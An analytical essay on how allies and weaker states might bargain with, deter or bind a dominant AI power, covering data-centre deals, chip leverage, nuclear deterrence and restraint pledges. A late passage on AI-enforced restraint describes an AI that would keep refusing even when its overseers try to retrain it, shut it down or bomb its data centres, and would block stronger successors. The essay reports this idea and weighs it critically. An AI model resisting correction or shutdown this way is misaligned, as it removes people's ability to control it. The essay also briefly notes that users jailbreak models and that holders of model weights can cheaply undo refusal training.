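In a 2026 essay for Forethought, Tom Davidson proposed a plan for allies that expect the United States to win the AI race. He thinks America could end up producing 99% of world output. His plan would first keep allies strong while superintelligence is being developed, and then have the AI itself refuse to attack them. He argues that the United States currently needs its allies to beat China, and that they should insist on the same commercial access to AI as American companies and comparable access for their armed forces.

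Access to superintelligence might be enough to keep these allies prosperous. AI creates value only when combined with factories, skilled people, suppliers and trusted brands, most of which are outside the United States. Competition between AI companies would leave much of the gain with the owners of these inputs, as in his earlier example of a German plant. This is plausible until machines also replace the skilled people, leaving the ally with little to offer but its land and minerals.

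| Lever | What it rests on | When it expires | How the dominant state could respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed access | AI companies want foreign customers | When selling abroad matters less to them than using scarce chips at home | Forbid the companies to export |
| Domestic data centres | The host can cut off the power | When companies have enough capacity elsewhere | Compensate the companies for their losses |
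| Investment in AI companies | They need capital to expand | When profits can pay for expansion | Bar foreign shareholders or freeze their shares |
| Chip supplies | America cannot yet make everything it needs | When it has its own supply chain | Stockpile, and build factories at home |
| Turning to China | America fears that China will win | When one of them is clearly ahead | Withdraw military protection |
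| Disabling data centres | America depends on a limited number of sites | When it can defend or duplicate them | Build secret reserves and threaten retaliation |

Leicht gives the most detailed version of the data-centre deal. The host country would offer quick permits and electricity, and the AI company would guarantee to sell its models there whenever it sells them in the United States. He thinks a country that could get a gigawatt of data-centre capacity running in one to two years would have a good chance of such a deal. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life. At that rate, opening a gigawatt site a year sooner would be worth about $5 billion.

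The host has more leverage over the company once the data center is built. Leicht estimates that chips and buildings cost roughly $50 billion per gigawatt, and the host could cut off power to all of it if the company broke its promise. If Washington ordered the company to break the promise, the company would therefore have a strong motive to lobby for an exemption. But commercial contracts often excuse a firm that fails to deliver because of a government order, so the host would need a contract in which the company explicitly accepts that risk. Leicht also thinks these deals would protect only ordinary commercial access. To get restricted models like Mythos, allies would have to meet American security standards, including limits on their companies' ties to China.

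Shares in AI companies would give allies less protection. Davidson suggests that middle powers could invest billions or even trillions in these companies once they go public, in return for promises of access. But a shareholder cannot overrule an export ban, and the United States could seize the shares. In 2022, Western governments froze around $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves.

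Chip supplies give allies much more leverage, at least for a while. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, Taiwan manufactures most of those chips, and South Korea leads in the memory they need. But an embargo would stop only new chips, whereas an American order could cut an ally off from AI in a day. If America's stock of chips were doubling every year, a complete embargo lasting twelve months would leave it with half the chips it would otherwise have had. If the stock were doubling every three months, it would have only a sixteenth. An embargo therefore does the most damage when the stock is growing fast, which is also when the United States would be working hardest to replace its suppliers. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* predicts that superpowers will manage to replace them within "a handful of years".

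Davidson's plan depends heavily on China, because he sees no alternative to American AI elsewhere. If Washington refused access and Beijing offered it, he thinks allies should be willing to send their chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead. He admits this is well outside mainstream politics. China would also be a poor substitute at first. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* gives the United States about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity in May 2025 and China 15%. European countries would risk losing American protection against Russia, and even preparing to switch could harm allies if officials reacted as they reportedly did to SK Telecom.

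The last and most extreme lever is the ability to destroy American data centres if the United States withdrew access to AI. Davidson, who credits the AI Futures Project with the idea, suggests that allies should demand this ability. Washington might doubt that an ally would ever use it, since doing so would enrage a superpower without restoring access. It would also worry about accidents and hackers. If seven allies each had a separate switch, each with a 1% chance a year of going off by mistake, the combined risk would be nearly 7% a year. Requiring several allies to agree would reduce that risk, but then a country facing a demand for its territory could not use the switch alone.

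### Useful factories, or a $500 billion model

Leicht's preferred long-term remedy is for allies to own things that AI needs. He imagines a robot factory full of sensors, where an American model suggests a change to a component, workers try it, and the results go back to the model. He thinks such a factory could be almost as hard to build as the model itself. He therefore wants governments to stop foreign investors from buying these assets too cheaply, and names Jeff Bezos's company Prometheus as a likely buyer. An owner might gladly accept a few billion dollars for a plant that seems worth a few hundred million, even though it could have given the country a lasting role in an AI economy. But if these plants are too old-fashioned to work well with AI, the United States may build new ones at home.

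Leicht thinks that if access deals failed, middle powers could be secure only with a frontier model of their own. A model that stayed a few months behind the frontier would not help in the scenario this remedy is meant for, where those months are decisive. In *The Moonshot*, he estimates how much money a coalition would need over four years.

| Item | Cost, billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | 275–300 |
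| Payments to limit political opposition | 80 |
| Staff | 65 |
| Buying existing AI companies | 25 |
| Computing power until the data centres open | 25 |
| Energy and grid improvements | 13 |
| Access to American coding agents | 3 |
| Total | 486–511 |

These are educated guesses, and some look high. He allows $10 billion for 150 senior researchers, who would cost less than $5 billion at his own salary figures. The total of $125 billion a year is affordable, at about 0.5 per cent of the combined output of the EU, Canada and Australia, which he considers the most likely members.

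The United States would be a bigger obstacle than the money. The project would need about 3 million advanced Nvidia chips and, at first, American AI agents to write its code, and Washington could block both. Leicht proposes a "coercion shield", in which the coalition threatens to withhold chipmaking equipment if the United States stops the chips. The threat would also give Nvidia a reason to lobby for the project. He hopes that Americans would not take the project seriously until it was too late to stop it. His strategy therefore works best if the project looks likely to fail, which would make it hard to persuade seven or eight finance ministries to support it.

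Leicht does not expect governments to try. He thinks each six-month delay would add at least $100 billion to the cost, so it could rise faster than ministers could agree to pay it. In a reply in *The Future's Not Set*, guywj calls Leicht's essay the best thing written on the subject but worries that it could become an argument for doing nothing.

### What governments have tried

The United Arab Emirates has gone furthest in trading data centres for access. In May 2025 it agreed with the United States to build a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, including a one-gigawatt site called Stargate UAE for OpenAI. That November the US Commerce Department allowed the Emirati company G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's latest chips. That is a little over 1% of what Leicht's project would need.

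Opinions differ on how good a bargain the UAE got. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) recommends that middle powers adopt "sovereign AI" strategies, which let a country shape and use AI in its own interests and can include alignment with a superpower. It argues that the UAE used its money, energy and location to win substantial concessions, and calls the country "a valued partner, not a vassal state". Leicht thinks the Emiratis were in no position to ask for much, because persuading Washington to export the chips at all was already difficult. Both could be right about 2025. The UAE got chips and a role in American plans, but Leicht knows of no data-centre agreement that guarantees a country equal access to future models.

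Britain's experience was worse. It signed a Technology Prosperity Deal with the United States that included data centres, but in December 2025 American negotiators brought food safety standards into the talks. OpenAI later backed out of its part, citing energy prices and copyright rules. OpenAI also partly withdrew from a project in Norway, which Microsoft took over. Leicht concludes that allies should make deals with companies rather than with the US government. The OpenAI cases suggest that companies are not very dependable either, at least before they have spent much money.

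Other countries have avoided committing to one side. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) finds that South Korea, Singapore and India delay decisions, align with a great power on some issues but not others, and act as go-betweens on rules for AI. This hedging keeps their options open while two superpowers compete for them, but it would lose its value if one superpower won.

Some papers also propose that middle powers work together. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* recommends that they buy AI for industry from one another, partly within Pax Silica, an American-led group on AI supply chains, so that their companies have reliable customers. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* suggests that they build advanced AI jointly, with the aircraft maker Airbus and the physics laboratory CERN as precedents. The first Airbus flew with American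 engines, so a joint project can succeed even if a key component comes from its main rival's country. But Washington might be less willing to supply chips for an AI model it regarded as a security risk.

### Does dependence run both ways?

Some of this may be too gloomy, because the United States also needs other countries to make advanced AI. Leicht himself points out that neither America nor the proposed coalition has a complete chip supply chain. Making the most advanced chips depends on the Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea, and China refines most rare earths. A country that bullied one supplier would give the others a reason to protect themselves. American AI companies also want foreign revenue, so a government that cut them off from customers abroad would anger some of its most powerful firms.

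Mutual dependence makes coercion riskier, as China showed in 2025 when its restrictions on magnets helped to win concessions from the United States. But the United States also has leverage over its suppliers. ASML's most advanced machines use a light source made in San Diego, so the United States could respond to a Dutch embargo by withholding the light source, which would stop ASML from building those machines for anyone. Each side could seriously harm the other, and the outcome would depend on who could hold out longer, which would probably favor a state with superintelligence because it could find substitutes faster.

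The dominant state's dependence on a whole supply chain also does not protect every country in that chain equally. The places with the most land, sunlight or minerals to offer, such as Australia, Canada and Greenland, do not make the critical chip equipment. When Trump threatened Denmark over Greenland, the EU could answer with tariffs because it has a common trade policy. To use chips as leverage in a similar dispute, the Dutch government would have to halt exports by its country's most valuable company to defend another country's territory.

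## A nuclear-armed state that refuses a demand

A country without chip factories or powerful allies might still refuse a demand if it had nuclear weapons. In an 80,000 Hours interview published in March 2026, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment notes that the United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic output, yet can do little to make it give way on anything it considers important.

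Suppose a dominant state demands a naval base and a mineral-rich province from a country with a small nuclear arsenal like North Korea's, and the country refuses. The dominant state would win any conventional war, so its decision whether to attack depends on whether a nuclear warhead might reach one of its cities.

### The chance that one warhead arrives

The weaker state relies on its second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a first attack. If the state lacked this capability, an attacker could destroy its arsenal on the ground and then dictate terms.

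Suppose 40 warheads survive the first attack and the weaker state launches them all. If the dominant state's defences stop each one with a probability of 0.99, the chance that at least one arrives is

1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 33%

Raising the probability to 0.999 cuts this to about 4%.

| Warheads launched | Each stopped with probability 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 10% | 1% |
| 40 | 99% | 33% | 4% |
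| 200 | almost 100% | 87% | 18% |

Destroying weapons on the ground helps the attacker as much as shooting them down. If a surprise attack destroys 90% of the arsenal and the defences stop 99% of the rest, only one warhead in a thousand gets through, as in the last column.

Even a 4% chance that a warhead gets through may be enough to deter. If each warhead that arrived killed 500,000 people, 40 warheads facing the better defences would kill 20,000 on average. That is nearly three times the number of American soldiers who died in Iraq and Afghanistan after 2001. American regulators value preventing one death at roughly $13 million, so the loss would be valued at $260 billion, far more than most bases or mines are worth.

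The calculation holds only if each interception succeeds or fails independently of the others, which is unlikely because the defences share radars and software. In the extreme case, every interception would fail if a shared fault occurred and succeed if it didn't. With an average success rate of 0.99, there would be a 1% chance that all 40 warheads arrived, and otherwise none would. The dominant state would be much less likely to lose any city than if the interceptions were independent, but much more likely to lose dozens.

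A shared fault may also stay hidden until the war. Suppose engineers measure a success rate of 0.999 in tests, but there is a 5% chance that the enemy has an unforeseen decoy that would leave the defences able to stop only half the warheads. The chance that at least one warhead arrives rises from 4% to about 9%, and the average number of arrivals rises from 0.04 to about 1. More tests would not rule out such a decoy, because nobody can rehearse against another country's real arsenal.

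### Could AI remove this protection?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes two levels of advantage that AI might bring. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state subdue others without disturbing nuclear deterrence. A "strategic monopoly" would overturn the nuclear balance and leave rivals at its mercy, perhaps through new sensors that could find submarines anywhere in the oceans or a shield that stopped every missile. The paper's best argument is that superintelligence would speed up all later military research, and so might produce weapons that nobody can foresee. Today's list of obstacles would not cover those weapons.

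Fearon disagrees in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND collection edited by Jim Mitre and others. He objects that if we assume AI can do anything physics allows, no policy could protect anyone. His strongest point is that a disarming attack requires thousands of uncertain steps to work together on the first try. Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, largely agree, though they give more weight to possible surprises.

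Submarines are the hardest weapons to find, because seawater blocks radar and modern boats are so quiet that they have collided with each other under water. AI could combine faint traces from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites, but Winter-Levy expects the other side to respond with decoys and jamming. Between the 1960s and the 1980s the US Navy tracked Soviet submarines fairly well, but never well enough to destroy them all at once, even though they were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters near Greenland and Iceland.

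Truck-mounted launchers look more vulnerable, because AI is good at picking objects out of large numbers of satellite images. But a country can hide them without advanced technology by covering roads with netting, building dummy trucks and keeping the real ones in tunnels.

Most of this debate concerns Russia and China, but a small state has fewer places to hide its weapons. North Korea, for example, has about one-eightieth of China's land area. Britain relies entirely on four submarines and normally keeps only one or two at sea, so its deterrent could depend on a single submarine staying hidden.

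Missile defence has been a losing strategy partly because interceptors cost more than the missiles they stop. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) thinks AI could reverse this cost disadvantage. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor $10 million. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000 for the leading state alone, that state could add interceptors more cheaply than its rival could add missiles.

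His numbers do not quite support this. He forecasts a tenfold fall in the cost of military hardware by the mid-2030s, which would cut the interceptor's cost to $1 million and only make the two costs equal. He also points to two rocket companies that spend 50% to 70% of their money on research and administration. If AI did all that work for free, their costs would fall only two- or threefold, and the rest of the saving would have to come from cheaper parts and manufacturing.

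His argument is stronger against a small arsenal. Winter-Levy gives a cost of around $3.5 trillion over 20 years for an American system that might stop North Korea's long-range missiles but not Russia's. A tenfold cut would reduce that to $350 billion, less than half of what the United States spends on its armed forces in a year. But a missile shield would not stop a weapon delivered another way. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can supposedly travel thousands of miles.

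An attacker could also try to block the launch order. Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most uncertain part of the question. Pimpale doubts that AI could hack early-warning systems outright, but he cites Anthropic's Mythos model as evidence that AI could find flaws an attacker could use to delay or confuse them. Governments can disconnect their most important systems from outside networks, and an attacker cannot test its software on the real target without risking discovery. Some states have prepared for the loss of their leaders. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, and the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to retaliate automatically if its leadership was destroyed.

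No state has shown that it could disarm another, and the evidence from 2025 and 2026 consists mostly of plans. The United States is pursuing Golden Dome and expects to launch the first of a group of radar satellites in 2028. Pimpale thinks these satellites could help find submarines and launchers. Kimball (2026) reports in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that the United States, China and Russia are all trying to upgrade their arsenals to close gaps they see in their deterrents.

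Much depends on whether AI improves faster than states can adapt. Winter-Levy accepts that a very fast advance could leave states dangerously exposed for a time, especially if it came from better analysis of existing satellite data, which other countries would not notice. A forum post, *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, argues that nuclear weapons only give a lagging state time to strengthen its defences, and that without comparable AI it could not do this quickly enough. The sceptics have the better case at present for large arsenals, but a small state has much less margin for error.

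A dominant state that could destroy a weaker state's nuclear arsenal would still find it hard to use that ability in bargaining. The weaker state would give in only if it believed the threat, but if the dominant state proved it had found the launchers, the weaker state would move them. The dominant state might therefore keep its advantage secret, as Japan did in 1904, and the weaker state might then refuse the demand because it wrongly believed its arsenal was safe.

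### Why the weapons protect a capital better than a mine

Fearon compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a nuclear crisis to an auction. Each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war, so a weaker state can win if it cares more about the outcome. This advantage is greatest when the weaker state's survival is at stake.

Suppose the weaker state values its survival at 100, the mineral province at 5 and a remote base at 0.5, and expects that a nuclear war would destroy it. It should then accept a risk of war of at most 5% to keep the province and at most 0.5% to keep the base. It could create such risks by putting its weapons on alert or by fighting near them. The table shows what these risks would mean for the dominant state if the weaker state launched 40 warheads in a war and each one that got through killed 500,000 people.

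| At stake | Highest risk of war the weaker state would accept | Average deaths if defences stop 99% | Average deaths if they stop 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote base | 0.5% | 1,000 | 100 |
| Mineral province | 5% | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Survival | up to 100% | 200,000 | 20,000 |

With the better defences, the dominant state would lose 100 lives on average if it seized the base, fewer than in many ordinary military campaigns. It would still lose 20,000 if it seized the capital.

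Nuclear weapons did not stop Argentina from seizing the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982, or Ukraine from occupying part of Russia's Kursk region in August 2024. Britain and Russia fought back with conventional forces. A nuclear-armed state facing a dominant opponent could not count on doing the same, so it would have to choose between losing the land and raising the risk of nuclear war.

The weaker state could try to make the province matter more, for example by stationing nuclear weapons there. If the mines paid for half the government's budget, losing them might threaten the state's survival. But the dominant state could ask for a little at a time. If it made ten demands, each for 5% of what the weaker state had, no single demand would justify more than a 5% risk of war, but the weaker state would lose half of what it had by meeting them all.

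Nuclear weapons are also a poor answer to an embargo. A government could hardly convince anyone that it would start a nuclear war because a foreign company had stopped selling it AI. North Korea can put up with being cut off because it trades little, but a rich country that relied on foreign AI for half its output would find isolation much harder.

The dominant state would probably have nuclear weapons too, but past threats suggest that these would do little to help its demands succeed. *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (Sechser and Fuhrmann, 2013) used the same record of military threats as *Goliath's Curse* and found that threats from nuclear-armed states were no more likely to succeed than others. The Arms Control Association's *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*, a review of Sechser and Fuhrmann's later book, gives success rates of 20% for nuclear-armed states and 32% for others.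 Nuclear-armed states succeeded only 16% of the time against targets without nuclear weapons. They had 10 successes overall, which implies about 50 threats, so the gap between 20% and 32% could be due to chance and does not show that nuclear weapons made threats less effective.

*Standoffs*, a chapter of the book, attributes this to the harm a state would bring on itself by carrying out a nuclear threat. A state might plausibly accept that harm to defend itself, but not to take something it could live without.

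Other counts show nuclear threats succeeding more often. Strategic Studies Quarterly reports that Sechser and Fuhrmann found 10 successes when they looked only at 19 cases involving explicit nuclear threats or alerts. *Compelling with the Bomb* (Downes and Glaser, 2024) finds a 30% success rate and argues that a state that can do far more nuclear damage than its opponent should have a bargaining advantage. A good missile shield would give a dominant state this kind of advantage, so its threats might work better than past ones.

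The 2013 article argues that threats work best when the challenger can seize the disputed item and can carry out the threat with little loss to itself. This should concern weaker states, because an army of machines could meet both conditions, while nuclear weapons meet neither.

### When the protector makes the demand

Many American allies have no nuclear weapons of their own and rely on an American promise to defend them. That promise does not protect them from the United States itself, and Washington can threaten to withdraw it. Denmark was in this position in January 2026.

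A country without nuclear weapons could seek protection from a nuclear power other than the dominant state, such as France. But a guarantor has less reason than the owner to risk its cities for a piece of land. If a nuclear-armed owner would accept a 0.5% risk of war to keep a base, a distant guarantor might accept only 0.05%.

A weaker state might think it safer to build its own nuclear weapons. In March 2025, after the United States suspended aid to Ukraine, President Macron offered to discuss extending French nuclear protection to European allies. Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, said his country should explore options related to nuclear weapons. Polls regularly show that about 70% of South Koreans want their country to have them. These debates were about Russia, North Korea and doubts about American protection, not AI, but a dominant ally that demanded land would add to those doubts.

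A country would be most vulnerable between starting a nuclear weapons programme and having weapons that could survive an attack. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, when Iran had no bomb, but nobody has bombed North Korea's nuclear sites since it first tested a bomb in 2006. A dominant state with better surveillance might notice a secret programme sooner, so countries would have reason to start before any state became dominant. Fearon adds that advanced AI might make nuclear weapons easier to acquire.

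### Attacking the lead before it matures

Rivals might also try to stop one country from gaining such a lead. Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to sabotage any AI project that seemed likely to bring a monopoly, through anything from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after mutual assured destruction, and think the fear of sabotage could keep every power from trying to dominate the others.

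*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) uses similar reasoning to argue against racing to build superintelligence. It argues that the winner would gain a decisive military advantage only if its AI could undermine nuclear deterrence. Rivals who believed it could do this would have good reason to attack data centres and chip plants before the project was finished. They might accept the risk of nuclear war if they thought a limited attack would not escalate.

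Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks the American nuclear arsenal would strongly discourage a large attack of this kind, because leaders take even a small chance of catastrophe seriously. Subtle sabotage is harder to deter, since the victim may not be able to prove who did it. He also suggests that China might prefer to let the United States lead and then copy its work. Weisiger thinks preventive war is unlikely if leaders understand AI's limits in battle, so exaggerated claims about its power could make war more likely.

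A small nuclear power would have a strong motive for sabotage but limited means. In Fearon's bargaining model, outmatched states have little reason to attack early, but a small state about to lose its only protection faces as large a shift in power as a rival near parity. Pimpale notes that interference works only if it comes early, because the most capable systems already exist once the lead is large. A government that waited until another state demanded a province would probably act too late.

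A nuclear-armed state that refused a demand could put its weapons on higher alert. *Against racing to AGI* predicts that nuclear powers that fear a disarming strike will move towards hair-trigger alert and take ambiguous warnings more seriously. If that raised the chance of a mistaken launch from 0.1% to 1% a year, the chance over ten years would rise from about 1% to nearly 10%. The dominant state would face this danger even if it never demanded anything.

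In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should make its AI industry more resilient and prepare for rivals' AI-enabled weapons, whoever leads the AI race. Pimpale considers a treaty that would limit satellites, interceptors or the computing power used for military research. He doubts the leading state would sign, because only the lagging side would gain. The leading state might be more willing while its own data centres were still vulnerable to attack.

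## A promise by the dominant state to leave others alone

A state that expects to become dominant has a selfish reason to limit itself, because rivals who fear for their survival might attack before its lead is complete. In *Demonstrating Restraint* (February 2026), L. C. R. Patell and O. E. Guest examine how the United States could promise never to threaten another country's survival and make adversaries believe it. They point to a precedent in the Cold War, when the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces to keep relations with the Soviet Union stable, even when this reduced its chances of winning a nuclear war.

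### Growing power and changing intentions

Two things make such a promise hard to believe. The first, which Patell and Guest call the power shift problem, is that as a state pulls ahead, it gains more by breaking its word and others can do less to punish it. The second, the type shift problem, is that intentions can change. Voters may replace a sincere government with an aggressive one, or the same leaders may grow more ambitious once dominance is within reach. Nobody has ever held that much power, so an official's record is a poor guide to how they would use it.

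Their model shows how much doubt a rival can tolerate. The rival attacks early if it puts its chance of being conquered above

*c*/*V*

where *c* is what the early war would cost it and *V* is what it would lose by being conquered. With *c* = 20 and *V* = 100, the limit is 20%. Suppose the rival trusts the current American government completely, but thinks each of the next three presidential elections has a 10% chance of bringing in a government that would conquer it. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%, so the rival attacks even though it believes today's promise.

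Uncertainty about AI makes reassurance easier. If the rival saw only a 50% chance that AI could bring a decisive strategic advantage, and a 60% chance that the United States would be the one to gain it, the rival's chance of being conquered would fall to 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.27, or 8%. If the rival expected to catch up within a few years, it would need the promise to hold only until then.

### Paying to be believed

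An insincere government can give private assurances as easily as a sincere one. Patell and Guest therefore look at four kinds of costly signal that the political scientist Kai Quek distinguished in 2021.

| Kind of cost | When the state pays | Example | Can it reassure a rival? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Only if it breaks the promise | A public pledge that voters and allies would hold it to | If the penalty exceeds the gain |
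| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Spending on a troop mobilisation | No |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | Upkeep of a base abroad | No |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers the money by keeping the promise | A deposit with a third party | If the deposit exceeds the gain |

Sunk costs cannot show that the promise is sincere, because an aggressive government has more reason to pay them than a sincere one. Suppose an early war would cost the United States 20. Suppose also that conquering its rival later would be worth 50 to an aggressive American government and nothing to a sincere one. The sincere government would pay up to 20 to avoid the war. The aggressive one would pay up to 70, because peace now also gives it the chance to conquer later. An aggressive government would therefore make any payment that a sincere one would, so the rival learns nothing from it. Instalment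 costs fail for the same reason, since the state owes them whether or not it keeps its word.

A public pledge works only if somebody punishes the government for breaking it. American voters might not, especially if the country seemed to benefit. Foreign governments usually respond to a broken promise by refusing to cooperate in future, but that might do little harm to a state that had outgrown them. Patell and Guest think such a state would still have some reason to keep its promise, since ruling as a tyrant is less attractive than leading a prosperous world, but they doubt that this would be enough to make it do so.

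### A deposit that growth makes too small

A deposit can deter a seizure even if nobody would disapprove of it. Suppose the United States leaves assets worth 100 with a neutral country and loses them if it seizes a territory worth 50. The seizure would leave it 50 worse off. But if economic growth raises the territory's value above 100, the deposit no longer deters the seizure. That takes a single doubling, which could happen in months in an automated economy. If the value reached 500, the United States could forfeit the deposit and still come out 400 ahead.

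One solution is a deposit that grows too. The United States could keep some of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely, so it would lose little by leaving them there indefinitely. If it always kept a fifth of its chips abroad, the deposit would grow as fast as its computing power. It could stop adding chips, but that would at least warn everyone else. A deposit with a fixed return date is weaker because an aggressive government could wait until it got its assets back and then attack, although the delay might give rivals time to catch up.

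The holder must also keep the deposit safe. If the United States had a 90% chance of recapturing assets worth 100, it would expect to lose only 10. The holder could lower that chance by destroying the assets as soon as it saw an attack. To recapture them, the United States would then have to strike the victim and the holder at the same moment.

Before it invaded Ukraine in 2022, Russia kept reserves where Western governments could freeze them. These reserves were something like an unintended deposit, but they did not stop the invasion. Russia's foreign minister later said that nobody had predicted the freeze, so a penalty agreed in advance might have had more effect.

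### AI systems that cannot or will not help

Patell and Guest also consider what they call foreclosure guarantees, which would make conquest difficult or impossible instead of expensive. Developers could build AI systems that lack dangerous abilities, such as designing new weapons or carrying out devastating cyberattacks. Or the systems could have these abilities but refuse to use them to violate another country's sovereignty, whoever gave the order.

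The simplest version is a clause in the model specification, the document in which a developer sets out how its AI should behave. The clause could repeat promises the United States has already made, such as those in the UN Charter. Even a clause that officials could easily remove would give other countries some evidence of American intentions, particularly if the rules required public notice before anyone changed it. Another proposal is to build limits into the chips, but its developers think the technology could take several years.

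None of this is yet a guarantee. Users regularly get AI systems to do things their developers trained them to refuse. Anyone who holds a copy of the model itself can also undo this training cheaply, and a government running its own military systems would have a copy. Removing dangerous abilities is no easier, because general scientific skill is useful for weapons too. A system might refuse to plan an invasion but help invent a better battery or sensor, which the army could then use without the system's help.

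Other countries would have to check that the systems they can inspect have the promised limits and that no secret system lacks them. Checking for secret systems is especially hard because it means accounting for most of the dominant state's computing power. If inspectors could locate 99% of five million AI chips, the missing 1% would still be 50,000 chips, more than Washington allowed the Emirati company G42 to buy in 2025.

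The restriction would also have to pass from one AI system to the next, since AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. Each system could refuse to help build a successor that lacked it. But if the restriction had a 95% chance of surviving each generation, it would have only a 60% chance of surviving ten. Making it more durable is risky too. Safety researchers usually want to be able to correct an AI system's goals, and a method that locked in respect for sovereignty could also lock in a badly written or malicious rule.

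### Checks on the people giving orders

Since the machines can't yet guarantee the promise, Patell and Guest also propose changes to American institutions. Presidents could appoint military leaders with a record of restraint. Congress could end the practice of briefing only a handful of its members on the most secret weapons programmes, at least for weapons that came from AI. The Department of Defense could declare that it would use such weapons only in response to aggression.

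Giving Congress more say over war would make a sudden attack harder to order, but the law's wording matters. A 2014 bill would have required consultation before a "significant armed conflict", which it defined as a combat operation that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or was likely to last, more than a week. An attack by machines that ended in a day would meet neither condition. The raid that captured Maduro involved many soldiers but took only one night. Covert operations are another gap, because the president can sometimes indefinitely delay telling the full intelligence committees about them.

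### Locks and automatic penalties

The most speculative proposals would restrict the weapons themselves. An "active shield", an idea from the engineer Eric Drexler, is a weapon that can fire only after an enemy attacks. Existing locks on nuclear weapons can stop a rogue officer from using them, but not the government. An active shield would have to detect correctly whether an attack had occurred, and its owner might fake an attack to unlock it. A missile that disabled itself on entering another country's airspace would be harder to fool, since it would only need to determine its own location. With either design, the locked weapons would have to make up most of the arsenal, and the owner could still build unlocked ones in secret.

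Automatic degradation would work in the opposite way. If the United States attacked first, the system would shut down something valuable, such as the power to American military data centres. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had a similar mechanism, which restored UN sanctions unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany triggered it in 2025, though Russia and China refused to accept the result. Iran was much weaker than the countries imposing the penalty. A dominant state would be far more able to disable such a mechanism, and would have good reason to fear that an enemy might trigger it with false evidence.

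Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept such limits today and are not sure that it should. They present the limits as options for a crisis in which preventive war seemed close.

### The second stage of Davidson's plan

In his essay for Forethought, Davidson proposes a plan for America's allies that begins with keeping them strong. If that fails, the allies would use their remaining bargaining power to insist that superintelligence refuse to help the United States attack them or interfere with their sovereignty. Davidson argues that the United States might agree because it would give up little. It could still become as rich as it liked, and its allies would keep cooperating and leave its data centres alone.

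Davidson's main objection to his own plan is that a truly binding version would give AI lasting power over the United States. The system would have to keep refusing even if Americans tried to retrain it, switch it off, change the law or bomb the data centres it ran on. It would also have to stop them from building a stronger system without the restriction. He expects many people to find this insane. Allies would also have trouble checking that the restriction was binding, because inspecting how developers trained the system would not show whether humans could later overpower it. He compares the task to predicting who would win a civil war.

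He thinks a gradual transfer of control is more realistic, with no clear point after which humans could not take it back, so an ally could not tell when its protection had become reliable. Davidson has suggested a milder version in which the AI would refuse, for two years, to help crush an ally. Those two years would cover a period of rapid progress in software, after which he expects the allies' control over chip supplies to matter more. But if the United States used that time to build its own supply chain, the promise would expire just as the allies lost their leverage.

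For now, he recommends that allies ask to see the specifications of powerful AI systems used by the US government and push for military AI that obeys international law.

### What happened when a supplier set limits

A 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense shows how a government may react when a company restricts how it can use AI. Anthropic had a $200 million military contract but did not allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. In January the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The company refused two days later.

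The government did more than end the contract. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and the administration barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company. On 3 March Hegseth declared Claude a "supply chain risk", and his department then ordered its removal within 180 days. Anthropic was reportedly the first American company to be labelled this way (Thubron, *Anthropic just lost another round in its fight with the Pentagon*).

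Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws, and the courts disagreed. In August the California court set aside one designation, made under a law that covers only sabotage or subversion by an adversary. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the second law also covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product. The majority held that Anthropic had done this by training Claude to refuse certain tasks, whatever its motive. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, wrote that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

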